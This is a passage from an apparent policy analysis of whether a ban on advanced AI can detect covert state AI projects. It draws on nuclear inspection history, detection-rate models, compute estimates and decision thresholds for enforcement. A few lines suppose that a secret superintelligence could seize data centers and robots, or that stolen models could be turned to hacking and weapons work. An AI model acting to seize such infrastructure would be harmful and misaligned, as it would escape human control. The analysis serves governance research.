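| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | War, a defector, overhead images and a surprise inspection |
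| Libya, uranium enrichment | 1995 | 2003 | 8 | Intelligence on its suppliers, a seized shipment and Libya's decision to disarm |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | about 2000 | 2002 | about 2 | An exiled opposition group |
| Syria, nuclear reactor | about 2001 | 2007 | about 6 | Israeli intelligence |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | about 2006 | 2009 | about 3 | Western intelligence agencies |

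Routine inspection exposed none of these programmes. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria were all under IAEA safeguards at the time, but these covered declared nuclear material. The Soviet biological weapons programme faced no inspectors because the treaty banning such weapons had, and still has, no inspection system. Moscow denied the programme until 1992, three years after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described it.

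The short interval for Natanz is also misleading, because Iran had been working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since 1985. The programme behind the plant therefore stayed hidden for about 17 years. In this case, a small research effort was much harder to detect than the factory that followed.

Iraq is the best documented case. IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), the inspected areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were developing machines that used large magnets to enrich uranium. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and abandoned it, and foreign experts had not expected anyone to revive it.

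The full-size plant at Tarmiya was in the open, without the fences and air defences that analysts might have looked for, though the army had closed off the surrounding area. Its electricity came through an underground cable. During the war, American planners thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. After an aircraft diverted from another mission hit the largest building, hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment, which showed that the plant was important.

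Tarmiya had a 175 MW substation. At 1 kW per chip, that could supply a data center with 175,000 H100e, well above the size that satellites are supposed to detect reliably. Satellites did detect Tarmiya, but analysts misunderstood what it was for. Analysts today know what a data center looks like and have better images, so the same mistake is less likely. However, estimates of what satellites can do often cover only finding a building, not identifying its purpose.

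After its defeat, Iraq had to accept inspections anywhere. The first team reached Tuwaitha in May 1991 and found wrecked buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, which Iraq claimed was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electrical supply far too large for that purpose. Around the same time, an engineer defected and described the magnet programme, and overhead images showed the Iraqis digging up and moving large metal discs.

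On 23 June, inspectors tried to enter a military base where the equipment had been taken. The Iraqis kept them out for three days, and by then the base was empty. On 28 June, they arrived at another base without warning. While guards held them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others chased the convoy and photographed the equipment while Iraqi security men fired at them. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes on 7 July.

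Davis and Kay, who served on the inspection teams, estimate that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. According to the Washington Institute, Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The inspections succeeded because they combined access with intelligence. Inspectors had earlier spent years in one part of Tuwaitha because they lacked intelligence, and intelligence agencies had not worked out what Tarmiya was for without access to the site.

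Inspectors have occasionally caught cheating with little outside help. When North Korea accepted safeguards in 1992, the first inspections revealed that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared, because the samples did not match its records. Checking samples against records is more like accounting for chips than searching for buildings, so the case gives some support to checking totals first.

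The table is biased because it cannot include programmes that nobody has discovered. Its average time to discovery is about seven years, but any programme that has stayed secret for 30 would raise that average if it came to light. Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain unknown. States that build a bomb usually want others to know, since a secret weapon deters nobody, and new governments often reveal what their predecessors hid. But Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons, and neither reason applies as well to biological weapons or to AI. A government might gain more by keeping an AI system secret and using it for years to design weapons or break into networks.

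### How the Additional Protocol answered Iraq

The failure in Iraq embarrassed the IAEA, and in 1997 its members approved a stronger model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Besides its nuclear material, a state that adopts it must declare things such as other buildings on nuclear sites, uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can generally visit these places with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country.

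These rules address what went wrong at Tuwaitha. Iraq would have had to declare the buildings next to the reactors, and inspectors could have asked to enter them. If they had found an undeclared centrifuge workshop, Iraq's failure to declare it would have been evidence, since a state has few innocent reasons to hide one. A similar rule for AI could require states to declare large cooling systems and orders for server equipment as well as finished data centers.

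The protocol has two large gaps. States can decline to adopt it, and a state that has adopted it can say that it is unable to grant access to a particular place. It must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors at a nearby location, so a government hiding a data center could offer them a neighboring building instead.

Baker reports no known major failure under the protocol but calls it nearly untested, since hardly any state is known to have pursued a bomb while applying it. In Iran, the exception, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites, at least some of them after tips from other governments, and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Checks can also take a long time. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared material or activities. This mostly reflects slow procedures rather than suspicion,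 but an enforcer worried about a training run of a few months could not wait that long.

Negotiators in the early 1970s chose not to give inspectors these powers. They expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, and thought governments would never accept inspectors with wide access. Intelligence agencies failed to do this in Iraq, and the rules changed only after the discovery of a bomb programme that had nearly succeeded. Baker therefore recommends that AI agreements start with a limited system whose powers states can expand quickly. If that system missed a covert AI project, states might not have time to learn from the failure.

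### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

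Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a scientific calculation. If there were 50 unexplained tremors a year, three random inspections would have a 6 percent chance of reaching a given secret test, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If better instruments cut the number of unexplained tremors to ten, the chances would be 30 and 70 percent. Three inspections with the better instruments would therefore be more likely to reach the test than seven without them. But neither three nor seven would guarantee reaching it, and the calculation can't determine which chance is high enough.

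Each inspection also gave the other side a chance to spy, which is why Moscow wanted fewer. Daley expects this conflict between verification and secrecy to be worse for AI. One data center may serve commercial customers, an intelligence agency and a secret training run, so inspectors looking for the training run could learn about the rest. Even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how fast a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its chips fail. Better AI would extract more from the same data, including data the other side had stored for years.

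This can create a cycle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more uncertainty, and opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access. Daley suggests designing monitoring systems so that the inspected side can check exactly what information leaves. It is still unknown whether this would work against a hostile state. His argument applies best to declared data centers, where the same machines hold both secrets and evidence. At a suspected hidden site, an inspector may only need to see whether the building contains racks of chips.

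### A model of hiding against finding

Inspection rights and detection technology tend to improve after a scandal, as they did after Iraq, while the technology for hiding a project may improve every year. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this race between concealment and detection for secret nuclear programmes. They give concealment a starting score of 20 and detection a starting score of 50. Their relative advantage index is the concealment score minus the detection score, so it starts at −30, and a negative value favours the side that is searching.

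Concealment then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while detection improves by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. A formula turns the gap between the two into a probability of detection, which never falls below 10 percent in the main version. The model assumes 0.05 secret attempts a year, or an average of half an attempt in ten years, and calculates how many would go undetected. Another version has a much larger programme of early upgrades, worth 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

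| Growth of concealment | Initial doubling time | Undetected attempts in ten years, usual upgrades | With large early upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

In the slowest case, early investment removes nearly all the risk. In the fastest, concealment outpaces detection by so much that the upgrades hardly matter, and about 80 percent of attempts go undetected. If states also attempt more secret programmes when they expect to succeed, the number of undetected attempts in the fastest case rises to 1.44, or 0.90 with the upgrades. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then have to restrict the technology or reduce the reasons for wanting a bomb.

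The formulas need correcting before anyone relies on these numbers. The paper first gives the probability of detection as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4 × gap))

At the starting gap of −30, this is about 0.0006 percent, although the authors say that the searching side is well ahead. The sign is the wrong way round. A later version, which adds the 10 percent minimum, has the opposite sign:

0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

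At −30, this gives more than 99.99 percent. The published results fit the later version, which yields about 0.16 undetected attempts in the slowest case, close to the reported 0.17. The first version would yield about 0.32.

The remaining problem is the model's calibration. Allison and Herzog say they chose the factor of 0.4 to match the IAEA's target of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions. But the corrected formula gives 90 percent only when the gap is about −5, so it implies that detection is almost certain at today's gap of −30. That is hard to believe given the record of Iraq, Syria and Libya. Even the 90 percent target mainly concerns material at declared sites, where inspectors know what they are supposed to find.

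Raising the concealment score from 20 to 45, which makes the starting gap −5, changes the result a lot. In the slowest case, concealment overtakes detection after about nine months instead of more than six years, and the expected number of undetected attempts rises from about 0.16 to 0.41. The paper reports that its results are stable when the starting gap changes by 20 percent, but this correction is much larger.

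They also base the rate of attempts partly on the secret programmes that came to light after 1991. If half of all programmes had stayed secret, the true rate would be twice as high. The model is therefore better as an argument for improving detection early than as an estimate of the danger. For AI, it leaves out the enforcer's main advantage, which is control over the supply of chips. A rival that found a better way to hide a building would still need chips to put in it.

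### Whether a lead can buy access

The lower-bar claim would be stronger if a country ahead in AI could use its lead to obtain inspection rights. It could offer something in return, such as chips or the use of its best models, or open some of its own sites to inspection. When countries without nuclear weapons complained that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear powers offered to accept IAEA inspections at their own civilian plants, which reportedly did much to ease the concern.

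Daley points out that a country expecting to fall behind may welcome mutual monitoring, because it would get early warning of what the leader was doing. The leader has less reason to agree if it thinks its advantage could be decisive. Daley has in mind an agreement that lets both sides continue development. Under denial, the rival would have to stop while the enforcer perhaps carried on. The enforcer would therefore have to offer much more in return for access, and a rival that feared domination might refuse any offer.

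The alternative is to compel access by threatening a rival's AI infrastructure, as in MIRI's "verification at gunpoint". MIRI expects that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would make such threats even at the risk of military retaliation. It uses the phrase mainly for pressure among countries already in an agreement. If existing checks on a member didn't satisfy the others, that member would have to accept more intrusive checks until the others were satisfied.

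Iraq shows how much force it can take to make inspections happen. It accepted them only after a coalition had bombed its cities and destroyed its army in Kuwait, and while sanctions were blocking its trade. Even then, its guards shut inspectors out, fired at them, and in September 1991 held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days over documents the team had seized. Davis and Kay describe the inspectors' right of access as unlimited in theory but dependent on constant negotiation in practice.

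Years of compelled inspection in Iraq also failed to produce certainty. The Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (September 1998) concluded that nobody could determine exactly what Iraq was still hiding, because Iraq had never accurately reported what it had at the start. Similar suspicions helped lead to the 2003 invasion, after which no active nuclear weapons programme was found. An enforcer that entered a rival's data centers by force would have the same problem if it had no reliable count of the rival's chips.

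Unlike Iraq, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so an ultimatum to either would be believable only if the enforcer seemed willing to risk a nuclear war over a project it had not yet found. The rival would know this and might refuse, or it might open its declared data centers but keep inspectors out of military bases, where a covert project would be safest. The enforcer would then have to decide whether to start a war over access to those bases.

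The threat would be much easier to believe if the enforcer could first disarm the rival's nuclear forces, but that ability is close to the military dominance that denial was supposed to make unnecessary. Anyone arguing that denial is easier than dominance therefore cannot assume Iraqi-style inspections of a nuclear-armed state. The enforcer would have to rely on what it can learn and block from outside, or on access the rival grants in a bargain. A much smaller military advantage might be enough to compel access if the state has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, and such a state would probably also have to import its chips.

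## What one missed project could achieve

An enforcer with limited access will probably miss something. The objection from hidden projects holds only if one missed site is enough to defeat AI denial, which depends on how long the site needs to produce dangerous AI. With a small stock of chips, that may take so many years that the enforcer gets many more chances to find the site, but a project that needs only a year could finish before anyone visits.

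### Why a hidden project might need more than a decade

The AI Futures Project's agreement takes full effect in 2030, about a year before superintelligence would arrive if nobody slowed down. In one branch of the scenario, China cheats, but its secret project still needs more than ten years to build superintelligence. When a reader asked why it would take so long, the AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress. The secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's stock goes to AI research, so the project has one two-hundredth of the compute that researchers use elsewhere.

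Such a site could still break every proposed limit. At the rate assumed earlier, 500,000 H100e would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days. The group argues that one forbidden model would not be decisive, because reaching superintelligence takes a long series of experiments and training runs.

How much slower the hidden project would be depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. If progress is proportional to compute, a project with a two-hundredth of the rest of the world's compute would take 200 years to do what the rest of the world does in one. But returns to compute probably diminish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries and assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips double the pace. Under that assumption, the hidden project would be about 14 times slower than the rest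 of the world.

| Hidden compute | Share of the world's stock | Years needed, if progress is proportional to compute | Years needed, under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | 200 | 14 |
| 1 million H100e | 0.5% | 100 | 10 |
| 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | 67 | 8 |
| 3 million H100e | 1.5% | 33 | 6 |

All four amounts appear in descriptions of the same plan. The lowest comes from the branch where China cheats, and the highest matches the 1.5 percent in Astral Codex Ten's summary. The summary also gives more than a decade as the time to a decisive advantage. If a project with 3 million H100e needed ten years, one with 500,000 would need about 24 under the square-root rule. "More than a decade" is therefore much more likely to be true of the smaller project than of the larger one.

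The table also overstates how long a hidden project would take, because it compares the project with all the world's research compute, and the project only has to match the best single company. In the group's other comparison, the project has a thirtieth of the leading laboratories' compute, and would need 5.5 years to do a year of their work under the square-root rule. However, the hidden chips would wear out. If 10 percent failed each year, the number of working chips would fall from 500,000 to about 174,000 after ten years, and research would run about 40 percent slower than at the start. One commenter on the plan believes that most such chips break after about five years of use, in which case the project could not finish without new ones.

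*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act, at around 20 percent over the first ten years. That is at least twice the figure of less than 10 percent that the group gives elsewhere. The post puts the risk that the agreement breaks down for other reasons higher, at about 50 percent over the same period.

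### The race between detection and completion

Suppose the enforcer finds each hidden project at a constant rate r per year. A project that needs T years has a probability of e^(−rT) of finishing undetected. At a rate of 0.2, a project has an 18 percent chance of being discovered in any one year and takes five years on average to discover.

| Detection rate per year | 2-year project | 5-year project | 10-year project | 14-year project |
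|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 76% | 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The top row corresponds to the seven-year average for known secret weapons programmes, so its detection rate is probably too high.

The chance of detection depends only on the product of the detection rate r and the project's length T, so a rival gains as much from halving the project's length as from halving the detection rate. This is why the AI Futures Project's estimate matters so much to the debate. An enforcer with a detection rate of 0.2 per year will usually miss a two-year project and usually catch a ten-year one.

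The enforcer also needs time, say d years, to confirm a finding, agree on a response and stop the work. It must therefore find the project at least d years before completion, which raises the rival's chance of success to e^(−r(T − d)). With a detection rate of 0.5 and a delay of six months, a two-year project succeeds 47 percent of the time instead of 37 percent, and a ten-year project succeeds 0.9 percent of the time instead of 0.7. The delay thus adds ten percentage points to the fast project's chance of success but very little to the slow one's. If a project takes less time than the response, even immediate detection cannot stop it.

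Gan's model shows how the time available to detect cheating can shrink during a pause. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly restarts at once, it reaches the leader's frozen level after 12 months. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because both countries have kept adding chips. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within ten months would work at the start of the pause and fail a year later. However, Gan's follower restarts its whole national programme, with compute that doubles every six months, which is more like a government seizing its declared data centers than running a hidden site. A hidden site's compute doesn't grow this way if the enforcer keeps new chips away from it.

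A constant detection rate is a generous assumption. Exposure is probably most likely while the rival is diverting chips and building the site, and less likely once a settled staff is doing routine work. The enforcer also doesn't know the rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.5 or, because the rival's secrecy is exceptionally good, 0.02. A ten-year project then finishes unseen about 41 percent of the time, whereas using the average rate of 0.26 would give only 7 percent. The difference arises because exceptionally good secrecy would lower the chance of detection throughout the project.

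### How much progress leaks to a hidden project

A hidden project can read published research, steal what isn't published, and copy finished models, so it doesn't have to discover everything itself. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much of the legal developers' progress would reach such a project under three policies. Under total research transparency, companies publish all their training code and algorithms but guard their models. Under filtered transparency, selected auditors see the research in isolation and pass on only agreed safety information. Under algorithmic security, the auditors send out almost nothing.

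The post assumes that half of progress comes from better algorithms and data, and half from larger training runs. Algorithms and data leak as information, but the gains from larger training runs leak only if someone steals the trained model. The last column below adds a rough calculation for a project with 500,000 H100e.

| Policy | Algorithms and data that leak | Trained models that leak | Total progress that leaks | Safety information the public gets | Years the hidden project needs |
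|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% | 9 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% | 11 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% | 13 |

(The post labels the first set of figures as the share of algorithms defended, but its totals come out right only if they are the share that leaks. Half of 67 percent plus half of 10 percent is about 38 percent.)

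The last column assumes that the hidden project's own research runs at a fourteenth of full speed. The legal projects run at a tenth, since Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Under total transparency, the hidden project adds 38 percent of the legal projects' progress to its own and needs about 9 years instead of 14, slightly less than the legal projects need. This calculation somewhat overstates the danger, because the hidden researchers would sometimes work on things that leak anyway, and some published methods would need more chips than they have. But it still makes a 20 percent risk easier to believe than a negligible one.

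The plan allows so much leakage because outsiders need the same information to judge whether AI systems are safe. It would limit the leakage by slowing research on algorithms and getting most improvement from compute, which nobody can copy. Leakage under total transparency would fall to about 21 percent if algorithms and data accounted for only a fifth of progress, and rise to 56 percent if they accounted for four-fifths.

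Nobody knows whether governments can control the balance. The group hopes that companies will invest less in discoveries that competitors can copy immediately, though one author has accepted that most of the slowdown must come from regulation. A commenter on the plan expects regulators to be too slow and distracted to cut the pace of algorithmic research by more than half. At the current pace, the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, so a model that takes a year to train on 80,000 chips would need only about 330 chips five years later. At half that pace, it would still need about 5,100. A hidden project that starts late in an agreement could therefore take much less time to finish than one that starts early.

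Governments might also restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, some aimed at covert projects. It ranks them by an informal judgment of costs and benefits, not by tests, so the list can't yet provide a detection rate.

An enforcer acting without the rival's consent is better placed here than one with an agreement, because it has no treaty partner to reassure and no reason to publish its methods. It also doesn't need access to the rival's territory to protect its own research.

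### Discoveries made on a few chips

A very small site might still discover better algorithms. MIRI, which wants to restrict both chips and research, concedes that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s. That figure comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which covers 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates the computing power used in the paper that introduced it.

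About half the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. The Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train on one machine with eight older chips. One H100 could now do that much computation in about 28 hours.

These figures count only the resources used for published successes. They leave out failed experiments, and often the later, larger tests that showed an idea still worked at scale. The study covers only the first stage of training and only innovations used in open models. The figures could also overstate the resources needed, because researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economize.

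The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and Barnett projects a median of about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if the trend continues. Much new research would then be too large for sixteen chips in a hidden room, but a project with 500,000 chips could still run 500 median-sized experiments at once.

One commenter on the 2040 plan believes that around 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This claim and Barnett's finding could both be true, even though they seem to conflict, because a researcher using eight chips can invent a method that saves a large amount of computing only when it runs on 100,000. The hidden project would then find good ideas but lack the hardware to benefit much from them.

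MIRI proposes to make such ideas harder to test. Under its draft, developers would report the code for every training run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would check that it used only approved methods, so a rival could not test a secret algorithm at scale on its declared chips. This would be an obstacle for a project with only a handful of hidden chips, but a hidden site with 500,000 H100e would reach 10^22 FLOP in less than a minute.

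A new method that needs little hardware from start to finish would invalidate all these estimates. The commenter who expects such a method wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research, much as the US government has restricted military radar research since the Second World War. Another participant replied that the American and Chinese governments would both still learn of the method if their officials were present in each other's laboratories. Either could then secretly run many superintelligent systems, and the agreement would survive only if each refused to do so for its own reasons. Secrecy could keep the method from small groups for a time, but it would not make a government's hidden project easier to find. The AI Futures Project has said it is open to stricter limits on research if the political will appears, but worries that they would damage public debate about AI risks.

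### Stolen models

A rival that steals a finished model can use it without repeating the training. If the model takes up about a terabyte, one copy fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so a site with 500,000 H100s could hold about 31,000 copies. The rival could use them to work on weapons, hacking or AI research within days of receiving the model.

The motive to steal AI models is growing. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), a statement to a congressional commission on China, Lohn explains that leading models have begun to give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. Anthropic had not yet released its Mythos model to the public, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. Lohn adds that China may also want the algorithms and the know-how to train such models.

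Theft gives the rival only what the legal developers already have, so it lets the rival catch up but not pull ahead. That is still dangerous if the legal developers are holding back. Under the 2040 plan, they would pause in the mid-2030s with AI at the level of the best human experts and keep it under heavy guard. A thief could use the same AI to work on superintelligence without pausing. The AI Futures Project's long estimate therefore depends on good security at the legal sites as well as a shortage of chips at the hidden one.

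According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan would limit the data connections of guarded data centers so tightly that sending out a model would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. At about 1.6 kilobytes per second, a terabyte would take 20 years to send. A data center that served millions of customers would need a much faster connection, so its operators would have to screen the traffic rather than only limit it. The 10 percent leakage of trained models in the table above is one author's guess, and a single theft at the wrong moment could matter more than the average leakage rate.

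### When AI does the research

Many of the older arguments assume that people do AI research, an assumption that is going out of date. MIRI's post about secret projects describes AI systems as not yet good enough to drive progress, and suggests watching the few hundred most important researchers. The innovations Barnett discusses also all come from human teams.

The AI Futures Project thinks AI companies are close to automating AI research. AI already does some of the research in other fields. For example, Gan, an economist, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra of the model described above and to write its simulation code.

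A hidden project could use AI agents to work faster and with fewer people. If each person has a 1 percent chance of exposing the project, cutting the staff from 287 to 30 lowers the chance of exposure from 94 to 26 percent. If automation also halved both the time a project needs and the enforcer's detection rate, a ten-year project with a detection rate of 0.2 per year would become a five-year project with a rate of 0.1, and its chance of finishing undetected would rise from 14 to 61 percent.

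IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less understanding of how much that automation would speed up AI development. Automated researchers also need chips, which a hidden project is short of. If each human researcher's agents used 30 chips, for example, a staff of 1,000 would need 30,000. A project with 500,000 chips could spare them, but they would then be unavailable for experiments. The legal developers, with far more chips, would gain more from the same technology.

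Automation would also change when a project is most dangerous. Gan's model follows AI from the point where it can automate the engineering work of AI research to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but the first half of the progress takes about 15 of them, because research speeds up as AI improves. If a hidden project followed the same curve over 12 years, it would reach the halfway point after about ten years, with about two left. An enforcer that found it then and assumed a steady pace would expect to have another ten.

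MIRI sees automated research as one of the main reasons to reach an agreement early. Any AI that can do research before the agreement starts is likely to be available to a hidden project afterwards.

### Whether everyone else has stopped

A hidden site with 100,000 chips is at the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal. Under the square-root rule, it would do research at about a thirtieth of full speed. If the legal developers moved at a tenth of full speed and 38 percent of their progress leaked, each year the hidden project would make about 7 percent of a full-speed year's progress and the legal developers would make 10 percent, so the hidden project would fall further behind. If the legal developers stopped completely, even a very slow hidden project would eventually pass them.

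Gan finds the same threshold in a more careful model. As a follower approaches the leader, it has less left to copy, so it eventually has to rely on its own research. In the model's main example, the follower's own research is about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level of AI, and copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's early progress. The leader can't stop research entirely, but it can stay ahead indefinitely by putting 0.86 percent of its compute into research, compared with 50 percent at full speed.

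An enforcer that continues its own AI development while denying it to others could miss a modest hidden project and still have the stronger AI, which supports the lower-bar claim. Its lead makes the hidden site less important, though no easier to find. That lead protects against a rival gaining a military or economic advantage. But if the fear is that nobody can control superintelligence, a hidden project that builds it is dangerous even if the enforcer built it first.

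Daniel Kokotajlo's group thinks a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under the 2040 plan, but might gain one if governments instead destroyed chip factories and stopped AI development everywhere. By 2040, the project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from fully automating AI research, while the rest of the world was still negotiating over how to restart development. The group doesn't think the outcome is obvious either way.

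The commenter who had proposed destroying the factories was less worried, because governments willing to go that far would probably be too afraid of AI to cheat. The commenter also put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at more than 70 percent, which over ten years corresponds to a detection rate of about 0.12 a year. A secret superintelligence might take control of some data centers and robots in a world full of them, but in a world without them it would have to build its own, and other countries would notice. The AI Futures Project's plan would keep a hidden project behind but leave more data centers and robots for it to seize.

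Even if a secret project passes everyone else, its lead may not be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader after a year. When the pause ends, the leader restarts and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's lead matters only if the follower can use it while it lasts, for example to break into the leader's networks or build new weapons.

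### A supervised project for comparison

If everyone has stopped, the enforcer cannot tell what a hidden project might have achieved by now. MIRI discusses a possible remedy, which it calls a "shadow" project. International authorities would give a closely supervised team about as many chips as they think a cheater could have hidden, and see how far it got. This would give an estimate of T, the time a hidden project needs, which is otherwise the least certain number in the race.

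MIRI is undecided about whether authorities should supervise research towards superintelligence. Sometimes the idea seems like good security practice, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. At other times it seems like a proposal that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". MIRI argues that if authorities could supervise such research safely, the world wouldn't need a ban. But it also dislikes remaining ignorant for decades while the uncertainty grows.

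The comparison project could stop well short of superintelligence and still show whether progress was faster than expected. It would have to keep its discoveries secret, since a leak would give the hidden project methods that suit its hardware. Its estimate would also be only as accurate as the chip accounting behind it. If the authorities gave it 100,000 chips but the hidden project had 500,000, the hidden project would work about 2.2 times as fast under the square-root rule, and would do in about four and a half years what took the comparison project ten.

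## How much error an enforcer can accept

Even an enforcer with a good estimate of what a hidden project could achieve is acting on incomplete evidence, so it can miss a real project or accuse an innocent state. The objection from hidden projects is only about misses. An enforcer could avoid all misses by treating every large building as a covert project, but it would then be accusing almost every state.

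### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

Suppose the enforcer combines its evidence about each building into a suspicion score. Ordinary buildings average 0 and hidden AI sites average 2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some ordinary buildings, such as hospitals, score higher than some hidden sites. The enforcer flags every building above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more hidden sites but also flags more ordinary buildings.

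| Ordinary buildings flagged | Hidden sites flagged | Hidden sites flagged with better evidence (average score of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 46% |
| 1% | 37% | 75% |
| 5% | 64% | 91% |
| 24% | 90% | 99% |

To catch 90 percent of hidden sites with the weaker evidence, the enforcer has to flag almost a quarter of all ordinary buildings. Moving the cut-off reduces either missed sites or false alarms but increases the other, while better evidence can reduce both.

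A low false-alarm rate still produces many false alarms when there are many buildings. Estimates of the number of known data centers of at least 1 MW range from 1,325 to 30,000, a rough guide to how many candidates an enforcer might face. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would flag between 13 and 300 innocent sites. If one secret project exists and the enforcer has a 90 percent chance of flagging it, each flagged building has about a 6 percent chance of being the project at the low estimate and 0.3 percent at the high one. If the enforcer initially sees only a 20 percent chance that a project exists, those chances fall to 1.3 and 0.06 percent.

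More checks can shorten the list. A second, independent check of the same quality would cut 300 innocent suspects to three, and a building that failed both would have a 21 percent chance of being the project. A third check would raise that to 96 percent, but the real site would have only a 73 percent chance of still being on the list, because each check could miss it. The checks are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a cold store that looks like a data center from above may use as much electricity as one.

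Inspectors make false alarms much less harmful, because an enforcer without them might have to decide whether to attack a building that probably contains no secret AI project. At 28 visits a year, the largest quota in US treaties with the Soviet Union or Russia, inspectors could clear 13 suspected sites in less than six months, but 300 would take almost eleven years.

False alarms can also come from one mistake that affects every measurement. A US-Soviet treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests, and American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. They corrected too little for the difference in geology between the two countries' test sites, so the Soviet tests looked larger than they were. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that six American agencies split three to three in 1987 on whether Moscow had probably cheated.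 President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. His successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 and a proper correction for the geology. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, believes politics influenced the charge, because it eased the pressure on Washington to accept a complete test ban.

### When the enforcer should act

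The evidence required depends on what the enforcer plans to do with it. Let p be the probability that a project exists, after the enforcer has updated its belief on all the evidence. Let H be the harm that acting would prevent if the project is real, and C the cost of acting, which the enforcer pays either way. Doing nothing costs pH on average, so the enforcer should act when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

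| Harm prevented, compared with the cost of acting | Lowest probability that justifies acting | Mistaken actions for each correct one, at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 1% | 99 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 999 |

A government that expects a hidden project to cause human extinction, or its own permanent defeat, will set H very high. It could then correctly follow the rule and attack on a 1 percent suspicion, even though 99 of every 100 such attacks would hit an innocent target. The "verification at gunpoint" that MIRI describes is based on roughly this reasoning. A government that thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller would need the probability to be a hundred times higher, and would see the same attack as unprovoked aggression.

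However, attacking a nuclear power also risks very great harm. Suppose a successful hidden project would do 100 units of harm and a nuclear war would do 20. An attack with a 10 percent chance of starting such a war would do 2 units of harm on average, so the enforcer needs at least a 2 percent probability that the project exists. If the chance of war is 50 percent, the enforcer needs at least 10 percent. These required probabilities double if the attack has only a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, because it then prevents half as much harm on average.

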